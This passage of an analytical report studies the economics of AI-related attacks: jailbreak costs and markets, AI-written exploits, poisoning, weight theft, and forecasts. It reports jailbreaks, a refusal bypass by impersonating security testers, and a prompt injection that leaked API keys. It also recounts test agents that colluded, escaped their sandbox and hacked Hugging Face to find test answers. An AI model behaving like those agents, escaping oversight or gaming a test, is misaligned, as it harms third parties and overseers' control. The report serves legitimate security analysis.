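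FAR.AI's $14,000 is an estimate for an attacker who puts in little effort and relies on the software. A skilled person might spend much less. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the six hours it took to jailbreak GPT-5.5 would cost $1,200. The security company Penligent reports that UK AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed those particular attacks before release, which may partly explain why FAR.AI found none.

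A criminal would probably need longer than UK AISI's experts did, because few people have their skill and developers presumably don't ban official testers for sending thousands of suspicious requests. Developers also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip, which would cost about $1 million at an illustrative $1.50 an hour. Attackers of the released model have to find a jailbreak that this search missed.

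Fable 5 seems to have been even harder to jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes thousands of hours of testing by its own staff, the US government, UK AISI and private companies. At $200 an hour, even 2,000 hours would cost $400,000. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak by the end of June. This is the developer's own account, but outside testers took part. Anthropic still expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. UK AISI had broken every system it had tested by late 2025, and in February 2026 it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

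Bounties are another measure of effort. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of Claude protected by classifiers. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it, and Anthropic paid a total of $55,000 to the four who passed all eight levels. That is about $15 per hour of participants' time, so many of them presumably took part for the challenge. A later programme, described in Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could help someone misuse Claude for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

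### When a jailbreak is worth selling

An attacker can keep a jailbreak or sell it to other people. Suppose it costs *D* to develop, *N* buyers each pay *p* a day, and it works for *T* days before the developer blocks it. Selling it is worthwhile if:

*N* × *p* × *T* > *D*

More buyers bring in more money each day, but they also give the developer more chances to notice the jailbreak. If *a* is the daily chance that the developer finds it without any help from buyers, and each buyer adds a further chance *b*, the expected life is roughly 1 ÷ (*a* + *bN*) days. The expected revenue is then:

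Revenue = *Np* ÷ (*a* + *bN*)

This can never exceed *p* ÷ *b*, however many people buy the jailbreak. The table uses invented chances of 5% for *a* and 0.5% for *b*.

| Buyers | Expected life | Revenue at $20 a day each | Daily price needed to recover $14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 days | $364 | $770 |
| 10 | 10 days | $2,000 | $140 |
| 50 | 3.3 days | $3,333 | $84 |

At $20 a day, the seller can expect at most $4,000 in total, however many buyers there are. To recover $14,000, they would have to charge more than $70 a day, even with a huge number of buyers. Professional criminals could afford that, but they would want to know what they were buying.

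Buyers can't easily check whether a jailbreak works. Days after Fable 5's release, a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some of the output hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest was general information that was already public, as Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek. Announcing a jailbreak is much easier than finding a useful one. A seller can prove that a jailbreak works by demonstrating it, but every demonstration risks exposing it to the developer or letting the buyer copy it.

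A jailbreak for a weakly defended model needs little revenue to make a profit, but it is hard to sell. One buyer paying $20 a day would cover the $58 cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in three days. However, few people would pay much for a jailbreak they could put together themselves, and FAR.AI found some of the building blocks for its successful attacks on public forums and in code repositories, where it thinks anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes.

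The best jailbreak to sell would be too difficult for most customers to make themselves and would keep working for weeks. How long it works depends heavily on the developer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have stopped it from discussing. After learning of this, the US government restricted access to the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. By 30 June, Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more innocent requests during routine coding, so each patch causes some annoyance to the developer's customers.

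Other developers may respond much more slowly. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI in October 2025. He sent evidence that the model had given instructions for making a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. A seller might expect a jailbreak of that model to keep working for a long time, though others could probably find their own just as easily.

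The seller also has to compare the illegal income with a bounty. In the example, a $25,000 bounty is legal and pays over six times the maximum income from sales at $20 a day. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks require participants to apply and sign broad secrecy agreements. Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets anyone report one and publish it later, but it doesn't pay, so a researcher with a valuable cyber jailbreak gives up less by selling it.

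### Who would pay

In a draft framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores what a jailbreak adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easy it is to use and how easily attackers can obtain it. A buyer would care about the first three for much the same reasons as Anthropic. But a public jailbreak is more dangerous to the developer and worth nothing to a seller.

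Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. A jailbreak can therefore lose its value without being patched, once other tools can find the same flaws.

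Criminals who develop exploits have the most to gain from buying a jailbreak, and they can justify keeping it to themselves. RAND used $500,000 as an illustrative price for an exploit that gets into someone's computer through Chrome. If a jailbroken model raised a group's chance of producing such an exploit by 10 percentage points, the jailbreak would be worth $50,000 to the group, well above FAR.AI's $14,000. A private jailbreak also lasts longer because no other customers can expose it. The group only has to finish the exploit before the model's developer notices the jailbreak, since patching the model doesn't take the exploit away.

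Terrorists may need only a few answers, so a jailbreak that works for a day could also be enough for them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the Nigerian group Boko Haram trains members to use jailbreaks for help with weapons and attack planning. That shows demand for jailbreaks, but not necessarily for adaptive ones, because simple public techniques still work on some models.

A state could easily afford to search for a jailbreak, but it may have less use for one. It can employ its own experts and run an open-weight model on its own computers, where no foreign company sees its requests. It would need a jailbreak mainly when a rival country's model was much better than anything it could run privately.

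### Do open-weight models remove the demand?

Misusers may never mount many adaptive attacks on closed models' safeguards if they can turn to open-weight models instead. But some attackers will keep trying to break closed models if those models stay far enough ahead of open-weight ones. Recent measurements offer some support for both expectations.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards hardly impeded the tests. Open models were also much cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both always solved. An attacker who is satisfied with last winter's abilities can save money and avoid safeguards by switching to an open model.

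The Amazon case also suggests that attackers can switch to another model. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5 and produce the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them, so an attacker would have gained nothing by using Amazon's method. Closed models with weak safeguards are another substitute, and FAR.AI expects attackers to try several other models when one refuses their requests.

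But UK AISI's comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the unusually large improvements in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, was four months behind on short cyber tasks but nearly seven months behind on a simulated company network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. But longer tasks are closer to what a serious intruder needs to do.

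Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, only partly narrowed the gap. UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the latest leading models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The Decoder reports that K3 beat GLM-5.2 and helped with exploit development without refusing (*Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). Attackers therefore had a better free tool than before, but still had a reason to want a closed model.

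A gap of several months between the newest models and equally good open ones matters little to attackers who can wait. Exploit developers may not be able to wait, because defenders can use the newest models to find and fix flaws in the meantime. By the time an open model catches up, the easiest flaws may be gone from well-maintained software. This would sustain demand for jailbreaks of the newest models even if the gap stayed short.

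Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks even though open-weight models were available, which is some evidence of demand for jailbreaks. But criminals may use a jailbreak simply because it is free and they already have an account. It would be better evidence if an attacker spent heavily to break a well-defended model when a weaker one was available.

Most misusers seem more likely to switch to open models than to develop adaptive jailbreaks, because open models already have the abilities they need and switching takes almost no effort or money. When a new ability appears in closed models, safeguards still delay these misusers for roughly the four to seven months that open models take to catch up. Adaptive jailbreaks of the best-defended models are probably already worthwhile for a small number of exploit developers, who have good reasons to keep the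 jailbreaks private.

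## How does AI change the cost of sophisticated attacks?

AI has made it much cheaper to find software flaws and write exploits for them, work that used to need scarce experts. This makes some elaborate break-ins feasible for smaller groups. But AI also lowers the cost of attacks that were already cheap, so it doesn't always give criminals a reason to change methods, and it does little to help a thief recruit an insider or sell a stolen model.

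Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that a shortage of skilled people has kept tailored attacks rare for more than a decade. Ransomware became popular partly because it works in much the same way on every victim, whereas someone has to spend time working out what is most valuable in one company's files. In the break-even formula, AI can therefore lower both the fixed cost of preparing an attack and the cost of adapting it to each target.

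AI could therefore spread elaborate methods, and the harm they do, without any attacker spending more.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' cyber abilities were doubling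 every eight months, that it cut this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and that both models exceeded the faster rate.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use, so the organisations may have found more flaws because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's main advantage in this work may be that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious. This would still save money, because people have to check what a model finds.

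In May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that early fears about the model looked exaggerated. But a quiet first month is weak evidence, because few attackers could use the model. Early users also found that people still had to direct such models and check their work, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026).

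### What a working exploit costs

The measured cost of producing an exploit with AI depends heavily on the target software. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers small packages of web code. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tests whether AI agents can trigger known flaws in the core of the Linux operating system. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) uses ExploitGym, a test in which models try to write working exploits for nearly 900 known flaws in browser code, Linux and other programs. The last three rows of the table are calculated from the number of exploits per $1,000 that *DoGNAVY-Exploit* reports.

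| Task | Model cost |
|---|---|
| Exploit for a small web package | 5 to 8 cents |
| Attempt to trigger a known Linux flaw, failures included | $4.00 to $4.70 |
| ExploitGym exploit, open-weight GLM-5.2 | $53 |
| ExploitGym exploit, open-weight GLM-5.3 | $116 |
| ExploitGym exploit, GPT-5.5 | $239 |

These prices are tiny compared with RAND's illustrative $500,000 for a Chrome exploit, but they show only that one expensive step of an attack has become cheap. ExploitGym describes the flaw to the model, and its usual setting switches off the standard security protections. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that the highest prices are for complete attacks that work reliably on current software, need no action from the victim and are hard to detect. The measured costs also leave out the researchers' own time.

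### Espionage with a small staff

The first detailed evidence from a real operation came in November 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them.

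Anthropic estimates that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work in the group's attacks. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The group got past Claude's refusals by pretending to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. It mostly used free security tools and focused its own engineering on the software that connected them to Claude. It could build that software once and reuse it on every target.

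If people do only 10–20% of the work, ten people can do what would otherwise take 50 to 100. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues class ten professionals as a criminal gang and 100 people as an ordinary state operation. This comparison overstates AI's contribution, however, because Anthropic's percentages don't cover everything a state's staff do, such as gaining physical access or running informants. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, reporting passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its claims.

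Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September the method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated, from state services to lone individuals. It also reports that free software now provides much of what the Chinese group had built. One Chinese-speaking group, which included two undergraduates, had AI search for flaws around the clock. A single automated process aimed at network equipment produced more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a month.

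The same report describes a Russian espionage group that used AI to check whether security products detected its malware, and to rebuild the malware until they didn't. In Schechter and Smith's model, exposure destroys the value of an expensive attack. Automatic rebuilding reduces that loss, although it can't make an exploit work again once the victim has patched the flaw.

Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such operations are. GovTech Review's *Anthropic study reports on AI use in cyber attacks* (2026) describes a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. In this sample, Anthropic also found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations.

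### OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents left one another messages on an internal software server and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face. They used login credentials left exposed online, exploited previously unknown flaws to run programs on the company's servers, and collected more credentials to get into other systems. They ran programs on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

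The scale of the attack surprised Cotra, one of the independent investigators. Cotra writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together on the attack.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Three days later, an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and they linked them to the break-in on 20 July. One OpenAI team had seen some of the messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled an outage in early July didn't realise what was happening.

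No criminal chose this attack, and none would have chosen it on these terms, because a criminal needs to expect an attack to earn more than it costs. OpenAI supplied the computing power, and the agents had nothing to lose by failing. Most of them already had the answer they needed to pass the test, so breaking into Hugging Face didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed that cost, but it says the agents responsible used "an incredibly large amount of reasoning effort". If each of the 700 agents had used $100 of computing power, the total would have been $70,000, which a criminal gang could afford. At $5,000 each, it would have been $3.5 million, well above the $1 million limit for a gang on the scale of attackers.

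The incident shows that enough computing power can replace skilled people in a long and complicated break-in, since nobody planned or directed this one. Barry (2026) notes in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and test results had already suggested that leading models could do this. OpenAI expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Still, the agents used unknown flaws for only some steps and took exposed credentials where they found them, as human attackers do.

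### Why better defence can attract AI attacks

Cheaper AI isn't the only thing that can make attackers adopt it. Bono shows how a defender's own investment in AI can do so. In his model, an attack succeeds with probability:

*q* = *q*₀*h* ÷ [*q*₀*h* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 + *δds*)]

Here *q*₀ is the attack's chance of success before either side uses AI, and *h* is how much the attacker's AI strengthens the attack. The defender invests *d* in AI, and *s* is how much the defender's monitoring can detect. Each unit of defensive AI has effectiveness *δ*, which falls as the attacker invests more in AI. An attacker who uses AI pays a fixed cost to adopt it, plus a running cost.

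In this invented example, *q*₀ is 20%, *s* is 1 and the prize is $1 million. The attacker's AI raises *h* from 1 to 1.5 and cuts *δ* from 1 to 0.25.

| Defensive AI (*d*) | Success without the attacker's AI | Success with it | What the AI adds to the expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 27% | $73,000 |
| 2 | 8% | 20% | $123,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 6% | $47,000 |

If adopting and running AI costs $100,000, the attacker won't use it against a defender who has no AI. A moderate investment in defensive AI gives the attacker something to undermine, which makes AI worth buying. The defender gains nothing from this investment, because the attacker, now using AI, still succeeds 20% of the time. A very large investment makes AI unprofitable for the attacker again and cuts the chance of success to 1%. If AI costs the attacker almost nothing, as Bono assumes is now true of adopting it, the attacker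 uses it at all three levels of defensive investment, and the chance of success falls from 27% to 20% and then to 6% as the defender invests more.

Bono also considers attackers who choose between a simple attack and an elaborate one. An elaborate attack touches more systems and leaves traces in each, so a defender who can combine those traces may make the simple attack more attractive. A state that badly wants a particular target would then simplify its attack instead of giving up. Hugging Face detected the agents by combining alerts in this way. However, Bono assumes that elaborate attacks are worthwhile if a defender can't combine the evidence, but not if it can. His result shows that a tipping point exists between these two cases, but not where it is or whether real defenders have reached it.

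### When cheap attacks get cheaper too

A group switches to a costly attack only when that attack is both profitable and better than the cheap one. AI can therefore delay the switch by improving cheap attacks.

In the earlier invented example, a criminal group would switch once the fixed cost of the costly attack fell below $100,000. If AI also halves the cost per target of both attacks, the cheap attack earns $300,000 instead of $200,000, and the costly one earns $350,000 before preparation. The group would then switch only if the fixed cost fell below $50,000. Because the cheap attack's earnings rise more, the group has less reason to learn the costly one.

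Real criminals have used AI in much this way. Anthropic's September report describes people linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. Most of their intrusions began with stolen credentials. One of them downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and had software search them for passwords and keys. Another took login tokens belonging to more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. AI let these criminals search for more leaked credentials and do more with each one.

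This effect could eventually reverse. If AI lets many more people run the same cheap attacks, they will have to split the proceeds, and a group with better tools may then look for attacks its competitors can't carry out. There is no good evidence yet of how many attackers are competing for the same proceeds.

### Repairs and restricted access

Defenders can use the same models to fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, claimed that leading models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three weeks. If the easiest flaws disappear from major software, the rest will take attackers more work, which raises the fixed cost that AI had lowered.

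Defenders must also fix the flaws they find, however. Bono points out that they have to do this without breaking their systems, while an attacker needs only one attack that works. A published patch can also show attackers the flaw it fixes. In *Patch-to-PoC*, agents given the details of patched Linux flaws took about 20 minutes per case on average in one setting. Triggering a flaw does not by itself give attackers control of a computer, but it gives them a quick start against anyone who updates slowly. AI therefore probably makes well-maintained software harder to attack and neglected software easier to attack.

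Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and used it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Restricting access to a model gives defenders more time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected organisations, and by September the company had found no malicious cyber operation that used a model of that class. A Russian-speaking criminal group had tried to get access to an unreleased Claude model. It hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system read, and the system exposed its API keys. The group then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days, but all its attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model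 failed.

Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models are making such restrictions pointless. In UK AISI's comparisons, the best open models of mid-2026 were four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, so restrictions still delay criminals, but only by months. Criminals also don't need the newest models for everything. The group that found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month used Claude models weaker than Mythos.

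### What automation leaves expensive

Automation helps attackers most with steps they can try many times and quickly see whether they worked, and least with steps that require waiting, persuading someone or collecting money.

| Attack | What AI makes cheaper | What stays slow or expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive jailbreaks | Writing and testing prompts | Keeping a jailbreak secret and finding buyers |
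| Data poisoning | Writing and posting documents, choosing effective examples | Waiting for a training run and learning whether the backdoor survived |
| Weight theft | Finding flaws, writing exploits, searching a network | Recruiting insiders, copying huge files unnoticed, running or selling the model |

AI reduces the cost of finding jailbreaks more than the cost of other attacks, because a model answers within seconds and software can score the reply. Developers can use AI to search for jailbreaks too, so attackers may find only those that developers have already fixed. AI also can't stop a developer from noticing a jailbreak once people start using it.

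Automation helps poisoning much less. In the earlier invented example, planting the documents cost $50,000 and brought in an expected $30,000. Automation could make that attack profitable by cutting the cost to $10,000, but the criminal would still have only about a 0.3% chance of success and might wait a year to find out whether it worked.

AI is already good at the kind of technical work that weight theft requires. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also got administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, although that doesn't show they could have copied a model's weights. AI can identify employees to approach and write the messages, but the attacker still needs an insider who is willing to risk prison. AI also doesn't shorten the time it takes to copy a file of several terabytes, and a well-run developer may notice the traffic.

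Zhuo and colleagues expect AI to help criminals make more money from each break-in by finding the most valuable material in stolen files. That should help with extortion, which is the most plausible way for criminals to make money from stolen weights. The Russian-speaking group that later attacked AI companies had already demanded $1.5–2.5 million for 26 gigabytes of another victim's data. Victims may not pay such demands, but if they often do, cheaper break-ins could make stealing weights worthwhile for such groups.

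## How can the shift be dated in advance, and what signs would show it?

A forecast of the shift depends on how far sophisticated attacks are from being attackers' best option, how fast their cost is falling, and how long attackers take to adopt them once they become worthwhile. Nobody knows any of these well, so a forecast should give a range of years and be revised as signs of the shift appear or fail to appear.

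### Estimating a range of years

AI lowers some of the cost of preparing an attack, such as the work of writing exploits, but not all of it. Call the part that falls *A* and the part that doesn't *B*. If *A* halves every *h* months, the fixed cost after *t* months is:

*F*(*t*) = *A* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) + *B*

A criminal group switches when this cost falls below a threshold, *F*\*, which is the most it can spend on preparation and still earn more than it would from the cheap attack. That takes:

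*t* = *h* × log₂[*A* ÷ (*F*\* − *B*)]

If *B* is at or above the threshold, falling costs alone will never make the group switch. Otherwise, the analyst adds a delay for the group to hear about the method, get a tool and start using it.

We can reuse the invented criminal group from the earlier break-even example. Every input is an assumption, though some are loosely based on real cases.

| Input | Assumed value | Basis |
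|---|---|---|
| Cost that falls (*A*) | $320,000 | Invented |
| Cost that doesn't fall (*B*) | $30,000 | Invented |
| Threshold (*F*\*) | $100,000, or $50,000 if AI also makes the cheap attack more profitable | The earlier example |
| Halving time (*h*) | 4, 8 or 16 months | Guesses, guided by UK AISI's estimates that models' cyber abilities doubled every 4.7 or 8 months |
| Delay | 6, 12 or 30 months | Months for malware gangs that gave up macros, about ten months for the iPhone exploit kit, two to three years for counterfeit cards |

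The formula gives these times until the costly attack becomes the better choice:

| Halving time | Threshold of $100,000 | Threshold of $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 9 months | 16 months |
| 8 months | 18 months | 32 months |
| 16 months | 35 months | 64 months |

Adding each of the three delays to each of these six figures, and counting from January 2027, gives 18 dates between March 2028 and November 2034. The median is in mid-2030, and the middle twelve dates fall between December 2028 and June 2032. These dates apply only to the invented group, but they show how wide the range is even when every input looks reasonable. The real uncertainty is probably wider. If AI also helps tools spread, fast declines in cost will tend to come with short delays, which makes very early and very late dates more likely than the 18 combinations suggest.

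The halving time is the weakest input. A model that can do twice as much doesn't necessarily halve the cost of an attack, and the cost of a jailbreak may rise as safeguards improve. Repeating one measurement on each new model, such as FAR.AI's estimate of the cost of a universal jailbreak, would give a better figure than guessing from general progress in AI.

The profit from the cheap attack matters even more than the halving time. If better defence eliminated that profit, the threshold would rise from $50,000 to $300,000, and the costly attack would become the better choice within four months even at the slowest rate of decline. The delay would then make up almost all of the remaining wait. But if $60,000 of the cost couldn't fall, the group's cost would never reach the $50,000 threshold.

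This method suits criminals better than states. A state agency that already has the tools can attack as soon as a developer has a model worth stealing, so the date depends mainly on how quickly AI improves. Researchers have had some success forecasting this progress over short periods. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes a team that, in early 2025, extended the trend on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, and predicted that scores would rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026. The prediction was largely correct.

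### The weight theft in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by a group of forecasters in April 2025, contains the most specific published forecast of weight theft. An entry headed "February 2027: China Steals Agent-2" describes Chinese spies stealing a fictional American company's best model. They use an insider's credentials to get administrator access to about 25 servers, and they extract the encryption keys by observing how the hardware behaves. They copy about 4% of a three-terabyte file from each server and finish in under two hours. The company's monitoring system notices an unusual transfer, but the spies still get the weights.

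This imagined operation combines an ordinary insider's login with a technique few attackers could use. Its speed depends on a data centre's very fast connections, so the file's size gives much less protection than on an ordinary line.

In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals the model once it can triple the company's pace of algorithmic progress, so the date of the theft should depend on how fast AI advances. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they revised this to about 75% in July. The scenario puts the theft 22 months after its publication. Extending that time in proportion gives a date of about February 2028 at the 65% pace or September 2027 at the 75% pace.

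In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress at Anthropic by about 1.7 times. The scenario reached that level five months later, so by that measure the theft was due in September 2026, but none has become public. They now think that if companies soon train an AI that can replace their researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and "maybe even the model weights". This is more cautious about the weights than the original scenario.

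*Security Forecast* (Dean 2025), the scenario's security supplement, also reports a poll from a November 2024 workshop on AI security. Of the 27 people who answered, 21 agreed that a state "will most likely steal frontier AI model weights from a US company" before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed. Someone who put the chance at 55% could agree as readily as someone who was certain, so the 78% who agreed can't be read as a 78% chance of theft. People who attend such workshops may also worry more than other experts.

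### Other forecasts and how they have done

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has mostly forecast attacks that use AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. In January 2024, the NCSC said AI would "almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks" within two years. Attacks did increase, but it is hard to tell how much AI contributed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, cites an 87% annual rise in ransomware attacks on industrial organisations. It considers AI's contribution to the theft of data and credentials limited and probably secondary to other causes, and notes that better detection could also raise the number of recorded attacks.

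In a later assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025), the NCSC thought it "unlikely" that anyone would fully automate an advanced attack from start to finish by 2027. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means 25–35%. In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction, using at least three previously unknown flaws by Barry's count. That operation fits the NCSC's description, except that no hostile attacker launched it. One such miss doesn't discredit the agency, since events with a 30% chance happen fairly often.

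The NCSC's other main prediction looks more accurate so far. The agency thought AI was highly likely (80–90%) to increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing methods rather than creating new kinds of attack. Most of the criminals in Anthropic's 2026 investigations used AI to get better results from familiar methods, such as stealing credentials.

Forecasts about poisoning are vaguer and much harder to check. Dean expected "some minor data poisoning efforts" between the United States and China in 2026, and there is no public evidence that these took place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that "the feasibility of tampering in practice has not been established," where tampering means interfering with a model's development to change how it behaves. This conclusion describes the evidence in February 2026 and does not predict when it might change.

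Manifold's prediction market *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of its models…* resolves to yes if Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic discloses before 2027 that it believes its weights were stolen in a cyberattack. In about May 2026, people betting play money put the chance at 41%. None of the four companies seems to have made such a disclosure by early December. One automated trader had put the chance much lower, first at about 25% and later at 18%. In its earlier comment, it wrote that a thief would have to succeed, the stolen material would have to include weights rather than just code or data, and the company would have to announce the theft.

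Some of the other questions show how much depends on the wording. In Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 forecasters put the chance that a particular Meta model would leak or be hacked by 2023 at 1%. It did not, but a different Meta model, LLaMA, leaked two months after the question closed. Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* includes a question about whether any leading developer's weights will be "stolen or leaked" before 2030. A leak by a careless employee would count, even without an attack. RAND counted at least one such leak by 2024, and arguably two, each irreversible and involving one of the most capable models of its time.

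Small prediction markets help very little in dating the shift. Manifold's *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights* gives a 50% chance of this before 2030, but only three people had traded on it.

### What to watch

Few signs both appear early and lack an innocent explanation. The table lists the most useful ones, with a rough judgement of how early each would appear, based on how the attacks work.

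| Attack | Sign | Who can see it | How early | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | Stolen accounts and API keys cost more | Security companies that monitor criminal markets | Months before | A police operation, or more demand for AI |
| Any | A larger share of break-ins start without a leaked password or a known flaw | Incident investigators and insurers | As the shift begins | Fewer simple break-ins, or better investigations |
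| Adaptive jailbreaks | Jailbreaks of well-defended models sell for thousands of dollars | Market monitors, and developers posing as buyers | Weeks to months before | Fraudulent sellers |
| Adaptive jailbreaks | Developers pay more for jailbreaks, or researchers stop reporting them | Developers and researchers | Months before | Better safeguards, or unattractive bounty terms |
| Weight theft | Outsiders approach more laboratory staff | Developers' security teams and intelligence agencies | Months to years before | Ordinary recruitment, or staff reporting more approaches |
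| Weight theft | Distillers gain less from their queries | The distillers, and partly the developers they query | Months before | A temporary safeguard, or a change in how rivals train models |
| Data poisoning | Buyers of expired domains replace the files that training sets point to | Organisations that maintain the datasets | Up to a year or more before any harm | New owners showing adverts |
| Data poisoning | Criminals sell poisoning kits or backdoored models | Market monitors and model-hosting sites | Months before mass use | Fraud, or tools meant for security testing |

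Prices are hard to interpret without sales volumes. If better defence makes stolen API keys scarce, their price rises and sales fall, whereas if more criminals want to use AI, price and sales both rise. Only the first pattern suggests that cheap attacks are becoming less available. A falling price for jailbreaks is also ambiguous, because sellers may be copying one another's work rather than investing in new attacks.

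Bounties are useful because researchers can compare them with what criminals pay. If Anthropic had to offer $100,000 for the kind of jailbreak that once earned up to $25,000, such jailbreaks would probably have become harder to find, but this wouldn't show whether criminals were paying the higher cost. A sudden drop in reports to developers while underground prices were rising would be more worrying, because researchers might be selling elsewhere.

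The share of incidents that began without a leaked password or known flaw can also mislead, because it rises when simpler attacks decline. Suppose investigators record 200 break-ins in a year, 20 of which started more elaborately. If better login security then halves the other 180, the elaborate share rises from 10% to 18% even though the number of elaborate attacks stays the same. A shift requires both the number and the share to rise. The measure also leaves out effort spent after entry or on deceiving people, so it would miss some of the effort that went into the Binance theft.

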